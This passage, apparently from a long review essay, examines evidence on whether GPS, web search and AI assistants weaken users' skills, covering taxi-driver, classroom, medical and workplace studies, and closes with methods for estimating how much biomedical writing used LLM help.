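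Acquiring the skill seems to weaken some other kinds of memory. The men who qualified were worse than the comparison group at redrawing a complicated figure half an hour after seeing it. *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, an earlier study by the same two researchers, found that taxi drivers also recalled fewer newly learned pairs of words. *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* found that taxi drivers learned the layout of an unfamiliar town better than other people did, but had more trouble with a new district that they had to fit into the London they already knew.

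Earlier studies compared taxi drivers with other people at one point in time, so they could not rule out that men with an unusual hippocampus were more likely to become taxi drivers. Scanning the same men twice largely answers that objection. But nobody randomly assigned trainees to qualify or fail. Those who qualified had studied for about 35 hours a week, compared with about 17 for those who did not, and Woollett and Maguire accept that the successful trainees may have inherited brains that adapt more easily.

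This is good evidence that adults can build a navigational skill through practice, but much weaker evidence that the skill fades when practice stops. Retired taxi drivers show the opposite pattern to working ones, both in the hippocampus and on the memory tests. This suggests the changes may reverse, but the retired and working drivers were different people. Most people who use satellite navigation never learned anything like the Knowledge, so they have much less skill to lose.

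### GPS and spatial memory

People commonly call any device or app that gives directions "GPS", after the Global Positioning System of satellites. It is fairly clear that people learn a route less well while following GPS directions. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) describes an experiment in which some people walked six routes with GPS and others walked them after a guide had shown them the way once. The GPS users were worse at pointing back to where they had started and at drawing the route.

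So people learn less about a place when a device leads them through it, but this does not show that they become worse at learning places without one. To test whether they do, Dahmani and Bohbot interviewed 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, to estimate how many hours each had spent using GPS in total. The drivers then explored virtual mazes without guidance.

In one maze, twelve paths lead out from a central platform, with pyramids, trees and mountains in the distance. The player sees two paths at a time and has to learn which one leads to a hidden object. A player can use spatial memory, remembering where the correct path lies among the landmarks, for example slightly to the right of the pyramids. A player can also memorize a response to a cue, such as "when I see the pyramids, go left", which is rather like following GPS instructions. Dahmani and Bohbot then regrouped the paths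 into new pairs. A player who had learned the location could still find the object, but one who had learned to go left now went the wrong way.

Drivers who had used GPS more did slightly worse on the first trial after this change, with a correlation of −0.22 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship). GPS use therefore accounts statistically for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores. In a second maze, heavier users noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and drew poorer maps (−0.22), but they learned both mazes as quickly as other people. Dahmani and Bohbot compared three measures of GPS use with eleven measures of performance, and nine of the 33 correlations were statistically significant. That is probably more than chance alone would produce, but all of the relationships were weak.

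Dahmani and Bohbot retested thirteen of the drivers about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more at drawing maps (a correlation of −0.52) and on the second trial after the paths changed (−0.68). These correlations are strong but imprecise because the group was so small, and the second could plausibly be anywhere from −0.91 to −0.10. On the first trial after the change, where they had found a link among the 50 drivers, the follow-up showed almost none (0.05). They warn that some of the correlations may be spurious, but they think GPS use probably caused the decline.

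### Do poor navigators use GPS more?

People who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS. If they use it more, heavy users will do worse on navigation tests even if GPS doesn't affect anyone's ability. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause.

Dahmani and Bohbot asked the drivers to rate their own sense of direction, to test whether poor navigators had simply turned to GPS for help. Drivers with more hours of GPS use did not rate themselves lower (0.07), so they had apparently not turned to it to make up for a weakness. But the ratings were a poor guide to skill. They were unrelated to performance in the second maze, and in the first maze people who rated themselves highly did worse after the paths changed. A driver can be a poor navigator without knowing it, and may still find GPS convenient because journeys without it tend to go wrong.

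A larger study also found a link between people's ratings of their own sense of direction and their GPS use, which Dahmani and Bohbot had not found. In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) surveyed 249 young adults and asked separately about four uses of GPS: turn-by-turn directions, planning a route, estimating time and traffic, and finding services such as petrol stations. People who rated their sense of direction lower used turn-by-turn directions more (−0.46).

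The survey also suggests that GPS users are less passive than people often assume. They used GPS most often for information about time and traffic, which local knowledge cannot supply. They used every function less in places they knew well, whether or not they thought they had a poor sense of direction.

In the laboratory, 61 of these people learned the layout of a virtual campus, then pointed towards its buildings and placed them on a map. Those who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (−0.34). None of the four specific uses was significantly related to performance, although the figure for turn-by-turn directions was also negative (−0.23). The result for dependence is hard to interpret because the questionnaire measures how much people feel they need GPS, so someone who has always been a bad navigator would score high even if GPS had done no harm. Topete and colleagues say that their data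 cannot show whether poor navigation or dependence came first. Both explanations may be true, they add, since people who lack confidence may use GPS, get less practice, and become less able to do without it.

Other results are mixed. Topete and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Toru Ishikawa in which people who had used in-car navigation more were worse at finding their way, even after allowing for self-rated sense of direction and spatial aptitude. This addresses reverse causation better than self-ratings alone, but the navigation test had only three trials. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, asked 108 Chinese students to find a building on a map after seeing it in a street view. Students who depended more on GPS were just as accurate and fast. They moved their eyes around the map slightly more,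 but this relationship was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

GPS may therefore weaken people's general ability to navigate, but nobody has shown this convincingly. Its effects on practices are easier to see. Dahmani and Bohbot mention the Inuit of northern Canada, who traditionally find their way by the wind, the patterns of snowdrifts and the stars. GPS gives the straight line between two points, which may cross dangerous ground, and a traveller who relies on it can die if the device fails. In a community like this, young people need to go on learning the older methods even if every traveller carries a GPS. London's taxi examination also keeps an older skill in use, since it requires trainees to memorise the streets however good the apps become.

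### The "Google effect"

Web search raised the same worry about memory that Thamus had about writing. *Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reported four experiments on this question. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed it would save the statements remembered fewer of them than those who believed it would erase them. In another, people were better at remembering which folder a statement was in than what it said.

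Daniel Wegner, one of the three researchers, had earlier described how couples and colleagues share remembering, so that each person knows some things and knows whom to ask about the rest. Wegner called this transactive memory. On this view, people now treat the internet as such a partner.

None of the trivia was online, however. The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society magazine, pointed out that people might have done the same if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend. The experiment is also not evidence of a lasting loss of ability, since people who expect to see a fact again have less reason to memorise it. To show deskilling, researchers would have to find that years of searching make people remember less even when they know that nothing has been saved.

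The failed replication often cited against the Google effect was of a different experiment in the same paper. Participants answered easy or hard trivia questions, then saw words in red or blue and had to identify the colour as fast as they could. A word whose meaning is already on someone's mind distracts them and slows them down. After hard questions, people were slower to identify the colour of computer-related words such as "Google", and Sparrow, Liu and Wegner concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet.

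In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 experiments, mostly with much larger samples. Thirteen gave a significant result in the same direction as the original. When a paper contained several experiments, they repeated the first one with a significant effect, which in the Google paper was the colour task. They tested 234 participants and found no significant effect.

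Betsy Sparrow, the original paper's first author, had not responded to the replicators' requests for materials beforehand, but she objected to the replication afterwards. In the original experiment, participants held a new six-digit number in mind for every word, whereas in the replication they held one number for a whole block of words. The replication also showed each word more than once per block. Sparrow also thought that some of the computer words were obsolete, since the original experiment dated from 2006.

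Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, repeated the experiment with a new number for every word, no repeated words, and up-to-date German terms such as "WLAN" and "WhatsApp". In the main analysis of 89 people, responses after hard questions took an average of 825 milliseconds for ordinary words and 821 for internet words. After easy questions, responses were slower for internet words, the reverse of the prediction. The data were about five times as likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

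The claim that hard questions automatically bring the internet to mind therefore looks doubtful. Neither replication tested the claim that people remember less of what they expect to find again.

*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), a meta-analysis of 35 comparisons from 22 articles with 30,889 participants, reported a moderate overall effect. That average provides little evidence about whether searching the web weakens memory, because the studies measured very different things. They include research on problematic internet use among teenagers, reading from screens, and tablets in physics lessons. One of the larger effects, 0.91, is for "cognitive self-esteem", which is people's confidence in their own thinking and memory. Individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38. The analysis also left out unpublished work, and studies that find no effect often go unpublished.

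### What design could settle the question

A correlation between using a tool and lacking a skill has at least three possible explanations. The tool may weaken the skill, people without the skill may choose the tool, or something else may cause both. For example, people who take little interest in their surroundings might both use GPS more and notice fewer landmarks. Testing the same people twice shows whether their skill declined, but heavier users' skill might have declined anyway for other reasons.

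Random assignment deals with all three. Researchers could test how well several hundred drivers navigate without GPS, then randomly assign half to use it on every journey for a year and half to go without. At the end, everyone would have to learn a new place unaided. Poor navigators would be spread about evenly between the groups, so a gap at the end would be an effect of the device. A further test some months after the first group stopped using GPS would show whether the loss was permanent or just a lack of recent practice.

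Such a trial would have to be much larger than the follow-up of thirteen drivers. Topete and colleagues calculated that a study needs 191 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, about the size Dahmani and Bohbot found. Researchers would also need to record phone use directly, since people remember their habits imperfectly, and to persuade drivers to go without GPS for a year. Experiments on AI assistants can be much shorter, because researchers can give people the tool at random and withdraw it within hours or weeks.

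Gong and Yang cite a randomized trial in which older adults who had never used the internet learned to use it. The trial found no effect on their cognitive abilities. But these people had spent most of their lives remembering things without a search engine, so the trial could detect only the loss of a skill they already had. Topete and colleagues suggest that GPS may do more harm to people who adopt it before they learn to drive, and a trial with experienced drivers would miss that harm.

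## AI assistance and the skills of its users

Research on GPS has not settled whether the tool weakens its users' navigation skills or whether poor navigators are more likely to use it. For AI assistants, researchers can separate these explanations with a withdrawal design. They randomly assign people to work through the same set of problems with or without an AI assistant and measure how well each group does. Then they take the assistant away and give everyone the same test to measure unaided performance.

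If the AI group does worse on the final test, its members may have lost some ability, or they may have missed practice that helped the control group. In an experiment lasting less than an hour, missed practice is more likely, because adults do not forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. Members of the AI group may also become less willing to try.

### Fractions and reading passages

For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems of increasing difficulty. Some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. People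 could skip any problem. Liu and colleagues took skipping as a sign of giving up, because wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on results.

The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading questions from SAT practice material. The table gives the results of the final test, when participants no longer had access to the AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
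|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to remove people who could not do fractions at all. But people in the AI group could meet this requirement by copying answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left the control group with fewer weak members.

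In the second experiment, everyone took a short pretest before the AI appeared, and Liu and colleagues used it to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 (an effect size of 0.20), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that AI made people give up therefore comes mainly from the reading experiment and the flawed first one.

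Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take, so that unaided work feels more tedious afterwards. The experiments did not test this explanation. Participants received a flat fee, so they had little reason to persist, and they might behave differently if they had an exam ahead of them. Everyone took the final test immediately, so the experiments do not show how long the effect lasts.

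### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61 per cent) said they had mainly asked for answers. On the final test, these people solved 65 per cent of the problems and skipped 13 per cent. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, much like the control group.

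People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the comparison does not show that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but it consisted of only three easy problems. The remaining 12 per cent of the AI group said they had not used the assistant. Their experience was much the same as the control group's, yet they solved 89 per cent of the final problems, against the control group's 77 per cent. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to make anyone better at fractions, so these people were probably more able or more determined from the start. The people who asked for answers may have been less able or less determined.

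One way around this problem is to randomly assign people to conditions that make using AI more or less tempting. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) did this with logic puzzles in which people had to put six objects in order from a set of clues. The 124 participants solved puzzles alone, then for twenty minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. One group had no help. The other two could see the correct position of one object by giving up part of the point they would earn for solving the puzzle, 0.1 in one group and 0.18 in the other. The "AI" was a simulation that never made mistakes.

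All three groups got faster with practice. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group whose help was hard to get and 1.32 in the group whose help was easy to get. One would expect this order if easy help gets in the way of learning, but the evidence is weak because the gap between the first and last figures passes only a lenient statistical test. At the end, the groups placed the same number of objects correctly, and the group that had had easy help took longer.

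Wu and colleagues' main finding is that people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers took this into account, the number of requests made no difference. This fits the idea that people learn from the effort they make before they get help, but the finding is a correlation, and determined people might both work longer alone and learn faster.

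An earlier puzzle experiment by the same research group, reported in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), complicates the case for giving people less help. Participants could ask for help once per puzzle. Those who learned the positions of three objects did about as well afterwards as people who had no help, while those who learned the position of only one seemed to do worse. Heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40 per cent of the puzzles, placed 4.2 of the six objects correctly at the end, against 5.0 for similar people who had never asked. Light users were not behind. Revealing three positions also seemed to widen the gap between people who had started strong and those who had started weak, because the stronger ones asked later and less often.

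### Learning something new with AI

Lost practice matters more in a school, where the AI's users are supposed to be acquiring a skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a withdrawal experiment run in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes spent four ninety-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints but not solutions.

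Pupils with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than the control group on the practice problems, but 17 per cent worse on the exam that followed, which they took without AI. GPT Tutor, which gave hints, largely removed this loss. Because Bastani and colleagues assigned the two versions at random, their result is much better evidence for the value of hints than the habits people reported to Liu and colleagues. It shows that hints can prevent harm, but not that they produce extra learning. The pupils who used GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less.

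Adults who already have a related skill can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library and gave some of them an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. According to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years*, the assistant saved its users no real time. Those who copied its code did worst, while those who used it to understand the task did about as well as the control group. As in the experiments on fractions, the participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

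The loss can also last for weeks. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025), some Brazilian business students could use ChatGPT freely to study a course on AI, and all the students took a test 45 days later. According to the blog post *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026), the ChatGPT users scored 11 percentage points lower than the others, an effect size of 0.68. The post objects to social media claims that the damage is permanent. A single test cannot show whether a gap is closing, and students who remember less of one course have not necessarily become worse at learning.

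### A gain that lasted a week

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and to write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly assigned each student to a room where AI was allowed, with a ChatGPT account already open, or to one where it was forbidden. Proctors watched both rooms. All the students then took a short test without aids.

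Students who had been allowed to use AI answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the others, an effect size of 0.27. The AI group's average includes the roughly one third who never sent ChatGPT a message, so the effect on those who did use it was probably larger. A week later, the students took an unannounced test with new questions. Both groups had forgotten some of the material, but the AI group still led by 5 percentage points, again an effect size of 0.27. The AI group also wrote better essays without AI, and graders who did not know which students had used AI gave its essays higher marks for clarity and relevance.

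Cheating explains part of the first result. Students in the AI room were more likely to break the rules during the test, and Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could account for up to a third of the AI room's lead. This estimate assumes that students who cheated scored higher only because they cheated.

Students with and without AI both spent about 33 minutes on the task, but those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more.

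Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to class about half the users as "augmentation" users, who mostly asked for explanations, and about a third as "automation" users, who had the AI draft their essays. Automation users handed in much better essays in the first session, but this advantage disappeared in the second. On the knowledge test, they first led the control group by 0.33 standard deviations. A week later their lead was 0.19, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The augmentation users' lead fell from 0.44 to 0.29. Here too, students chose how to use the AI, and the subgroups are small, but the results don't suggest that students who let the AI write for them learned less than students who had no AI.

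The control students guessed that AI would have raised their scores by 25 points, about five times the real effect. Students who had used it were close, guessing 4 points. But experience with AI does not always correct people's expectations, since the Turkish pupils had misjudged its effect on their own learning.

Contractor and Reyes then compare their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. They mention two other experiments that retested people, one on cover letters after a day and one on programming after a week, and both found gains of 0.41. They do not include Barcaui's experiment, which found a loss after 45 days, the longest of the four delays.

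Futurism's *Lesson Unlearned* reports that discrepancies in the analysis led Springer Nature to retract a much-cited meta-analysis of 51 studies that had claimed large benefits from ChatGPT. A later meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found that the effect did not differ significantly with the length of the study, the subject or the version of the model. This offers little reassurance about long-term use, because most studies of AI and learning have been short.

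### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed ordinary use for far longer. They obtained 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The records include monthly closed-book exams, homework marks, and the time between opening an assignment online and submitting it. In June 2025 the pupils reported when they had first used generative AI, and about 80 per cent had used it by then.

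No one had assigned these pupils to use AI, so Strömberg and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design. For pupils who started in October 2024, for example, they take the change in exam scores between September and each later month and subtract the change over the same months among pupils who never took up AI. If the first group's scores fell by 15 points and the second's by 2, the estimated effect is a loss of 13 points. Because the method compares only changes, one group can be stronger to begin with, but the estimate is biased if the two groups would have changed by different amounts without AI.

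Within six months of pupils starting to use AI, their homework marks had risen by 18 per cent and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but their scores in the monthly exams had fallen by 20 per cent. Exam scores fell by 5 per cent among pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week and by 30 per cent among those who used it for five hours or more.

Several checks support a causal interpretation. The two groups' scores had moved together before the users started. The result was similar on exams that the whole county sat, so it does not depend on teachers changing their own tests. Pupils reported their starting dates from memory, although teachers had told them to look up the date they registered. If pupils had given dates that were too late, their scores would have fallen before the reported start, but there was no such fall.

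The size of the loss, 1.4 standard deviations, is harder to accept. Gabriel Demombynes, in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, calls it extraordinarily large by the standards of education research. Strömberg and colleagues point out that Bastani and colleagues found a similar percentage loss, 17 per cent, in Turkey. But that loss is only 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.84 for the Chinese pupils in mathematics alone. The Chinese pupils also spent only two to three hours less a week on homework, about 5 or 6 per cent of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suspect that the same pupils were handing other schoolwork to AI as well, and that pupils who skip practice also get less out of lessons.

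Demombynes suggests that a shock, such as parents leaving to work in another part of the country, may have both lowered a pupil's marks and led the pupil to use AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such shocks would also have hit pupils who did not use AI, especially in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used it. Only five non-users in the sample saw their marks fall by at least 20 per cent over six months. Shocks may therefore have inflated the estimate a little, but they can't account for most of it.

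News reports gave more attention to the entrance exams for senior high school and college, where the losses were 24 and 18 per cent. Those figures apply only to pupils who had used AI for two years or more, and the average loss among all users was about 7 per cent. Pupils with two years' use had started by mid-2023, when AI was still rare in the county, so they were an unusual minority. Each pupil also has only one or two entrance exam scores, so Strömberg and colleagues could not check whether the scores of users and non-users had followed the same trend before the users started using AI. It does make sense that losses would build up slowly, since an entrance exam covers several years' work and a recent user learned most of it without AI.

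Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81 per cent finished their homework faster than even the quickest non-users. Strömberg and colleagues take this as a sign that they were having AI do it. AI users who took as long as non-users got similar exam scores and better homework marks, and they had not been better pupils beforehand. This agrees with what Contractor and Reyes found when both groups spent the same amount of time. The losses also shrank as AI became more familiar. The loss five months after starting fell from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 16 per cent by June 2025, and the pattern was the same for a fixed group of early users.

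### Word problems and A grades

Another approach is to compare tasks that AI can do with tasks that it can't. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds, but this is much harder with a problem that requires reading a graph and moving points on the screen. If students had become quicker, or the platform had changed, the time spent on both kinds of problem should have changed together.

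Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time that college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. The fall was 31 per cent in high school and 9 per cent in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5 (about age ten). In college placement tests, the same gap appeared only when students were unsupervised.

Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at questions that test whether students remember earlier material. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have been 60 per cent likely to be right would have about a 53 per cent chance. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent, presumably because AI was answering.

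The supervised result comes from only about 6,700 answers, and the true fall could be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. The records also do not show who used AI. Study times and test results both fell for the same kind of problem, but they come from separate sets of data, which do not show whether the students who hurried were the ones who forgot. Sina Rismanchian told FutureEd, an education research centre, that the same thing might be happening in writing and science, but the ALEKS data cover only mathematics.

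*Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) compares how grades changed in courses with a high and a low share of writing and coding tasks, which AI does well. It uses 507,076 grades from a large public university in Texas that posts its syllabuses online. Chirikov calculated each course's share from its autumn 2022 syllabus, published before ChatGPT existed.

The share of A grades rose by an estimated 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding than in a course with none. A widely repeated summary describes this less exactly as the extra rise in high-exposure courses. In the average course, about a quarter of the tasks are writing or coding. Across all 319 courses, the share of A grades rose from 44 per cent in 2022 to 48 per cent in 2025.

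If grades had risen because students were learning more, they should have risen in courses that relied on supervised exams as well as in those that relied on homework. Chirikov found almost no effect of exposure in courses where homework counted for little, and an effect 16 points larger where it counted for more. A similar comparison based on oral presentations, where AI is less useful, found no difference. This is good evidence that AI was doing some of the homework, but it doesn't show what students could do without AI, because Chirikov measured only grades.

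### Doctors and customer-support agents

Professionals have already learned the skill, so an experiment on them can detect a loss and not just a missed gain. The best-known evidence comes from Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to look for growths that may turn into bowel cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the system was on.

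The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The nineteen doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, the kind of growth that matters most, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Doctors who get used to a machine that points out growths may search less carefully without it.

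The study had no control group of centres that never received the system, so anything else that changed over the winter could have contributed. The centres were also busier afterwards, with 734 AI-assisted examinations on top of the 648 without AI, and tired or rushed doctors may miss growths. The comparison does show that a hospital cannot assume its doctors will perform as before when the system is off. To find out whether the system caused the fall, researchers would have to introduce it at randomly chosen centres and measure the same doctors again after several weeks without it.

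*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found a different result among more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI that suggested replies. When the system failed, agents who had worked with it still performed better than they had before it arrived. The AI had learned from the best agents' conversations, so less experienced agents may have picked up good habits by reading its suggestions. Colonoscopy software that marks a spot on the screen shows a doctor where to look without teaching them how to find the next one.

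### Brain recordings and PISA scores

In 2025 many newspapers reported that ChatGPT harms the brain, citing *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kosmyna and her colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people writing essays. Some used ChatGPT, some a search engine and some neither. In the ChatGPT group, signals from different parts of the brain were less strongly connected, and many members could not quote from the essay they had just finished.

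The recordings show that people were less engaged in the task while a machine did much of it, and their failure to quote the text is unsurprising, since they had written little of it. Neither result is a sign of damage. A person watching a film of a piano recital has less activity in the parts of the brain that move the fingers than the pianist does, and watching does them no harm. To show a loss of skill, the researchers would have had to measure how well people wrote unaided before and after using ChatGPT. In a final session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and others used it for the first time, but only eighteen people took part, too few for firm conclusions.

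Falling scores in PISA 2025, the international tests of fifteen-year-olds, are also weak evidence about AI on their own. Different pupils take the tests each time, and nearly all of them now live in countries where AI is easy to get, so no comparison group exists. Scores were already falling before ChatGPT came out. Between 2018 and 2022 the average for the wealthy countries of the OECD fell by about 15 points in mathematics and 10 in reading. Pupils tested in 2025 had also missed school during the pandemic at about the age of ten. AI may have added to the decline, but national averages don't show how much. Comparing heavier and lighter users of AI within a country would raise the same problem of reverse causation as the research on GPS.

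### Why some studies find harm and others gains

Contractor and Reyes think the studies differ mainly in what the AI did during practice. Losses often come from settings where it could do the learner's work, and gains from settings where it coached the learner. Salomon and colleagues made a similar argument in 1991, that lasting effects depend on the user's "mindful engagement". The Turkish experiment supports the idea because it randomly assigned pupils to a version that would give answers or a version that gave hints. The earlier puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues also assigned two kinds of help at random, but these differed only in how many positions they revealed, so it did not compare answers with coaching. In the experiments on fractions and programming, people who asked for answers did worse than people who used the AI to understand the task, but participants chose how to use it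 rather than being assigned at random.

The idea does not explain the Middlebury result, though, because those students had an ordinary chatbot that would write the whole essay if they asked. Unlike students at home, they had time set aside, up to 35 minutes in a room with nothing else to do, and they could win money for correct answers. Contractor and Reyes therefore say they measured learning per unit of time. Students at home often use AI to finish sooner, as the Chinese pupils did, and an explanation that teaches more per minute may not make up for spending a third less time. That would also explain why the AI users in China who spent as long on their homework as everyone else lost nothing.

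The kind of learning also matters, but it doesn't fully explain why the results differ. The Middlebury students learned facts about a new topic, which a clear explanation can provide, whereas fractions and programming take practice. But Barcaui's students were also learning about a new topic, and they remembered less of it.

Students' ability does not explain the differing results either. At Middlebury, the students with the lowest grades gained almost nothing from AI and those above them gained more. In the Chinese schools, the strongest pupils lost the most. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving all students the same chatbot, fixing the study time for half of them, and letting the other half leave when they finished.

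### Recovery, childhood and years of use

None of these experiments gave people their AI back, or took it away for a month, and then retested them, so they do not show whether people recover from a loss of practice or patience. Evidence from London taxi drivers hints that they might or might not, because retired drivers seem to lose the changes their training produced, which means the brain keeps adjusting to what a person does. A colonoscopist who had grown careless might recover within a week, but someone who never learned to program without help would have to start from the beginning.

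Researchers who study medical training call the second case "never-skilling". It worries them more than skill loss among experts, because an expert who has lost some skill still knows what good work looks like and can tell when the AI is wrong.

Never-skilling would be most likely in children, but there is little evidence about them. Rismanchian and colleagues found no change in the time that ten-year-olds spent on word problems, perhaps because few of them had used AI on their own. The Chinese data begin at about the age of twelve, and pupils in the youngest three grades lost more than older pupils (24 per cent compared with 17 per cent). No study described here follows children who had access to a chatbot before they could write a paragraph.

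Nobody has been able to study long-term use, because ChatGPT has been available for only four years. A child who started school at six in September 2023, the first school year to begin after its release, is now nine. The longest record, the Chinese one, covers 30 months. Both the models and the pupils' habits changed during that time, so the first users' experience may not be a guide to what happens next.

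## AI and the variety of written and spoken language

People pick up the standards of everyday language mostly by reading and listening to one another, so text written with a chatbot's help could change how people write and speak even if they never use a chatbot themselves. Experiments on learning miss this effect because they measure what people can do once they no longer have the AI. Researchers have looked for new habits of wording and for homogenisation, in which different people's texts grow more alike.

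### Detecting AI-assisted writing

Software that tries to recognise AI writing in a single text often gets it wrong. Researchers do better with large collections of texts, because language models use some words far more often than people do. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave an OpenAI model the first halves of 100,000 English news sentences and compared its endings with the journalists' endings. "Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists' endings.

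Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, studied word use in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They adapted the method used to estimate the toll of an epidemic, which compares the deaths in a given year with the number expected from earlier years. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024 if LLMs had made no difference. "Delves" was 28 times as common as predicted. "Potential", a much more ordinary word, appeared in an extra 5.2 per cent of all abstracts, which suggests that at least 5.2 per cent had passed through an LLM. Pooling words raised this minimum to 13.4 per cent for a set of ten common words and 13.6 per cent for a separate set of 291 rare ones.

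Vocabulary also changes for reasons other than AI. In 2021 the same method picked out 190 words, but nearly all of them concerned the subject of the research, such as "respiratory". The 454 words it picked out in 2024 were almost all style words, such as "showcasing", and no event in medicine explains why thousands of authors would suddenly start using them.

Counting how many more abstracts than expected contain a given word greatly underestimates the share written with LLM help. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) show why in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, using the word "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50 per cent of the abstracts in their collection, 17 points above the expected 33 per cent. But an LLM can add "these" only to an abstract that would otherwise lack it. Since 67 per cent would have lacked it, LLMs must have helped with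 at least 17/67 of the abstracts, or 25 per cent.

Let β be the share of papers written with AI help and q the share that contain at least one marker word. Let p be the share that would contain one if people had written every paper unaided, and m the share of AI-assisted papers that contain one. Then q = (1 − β)p + βm, which gives β = (q − p)/(m − p). Nobody knows m, but it cannot exceed 1, so β is at least (q − p)/(1 − p). Holzwarth and colleagues therefore chose sets of marker words so large that nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one, which puts m close to 1 and this minimum close to the true value of β.

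They applied this to the full text of nearly 1.2 million open-access papers and estimated that LLMs had helped with 89 per cent of those from December 2025 and 52 per cent of those from 2024 as a whole. These totals include papers in which a chatbot only tidied the English of one section. Among random 255-word passages from December 2025, the share was 68 per cent in discussion sections and 32 per cent in methods sections.

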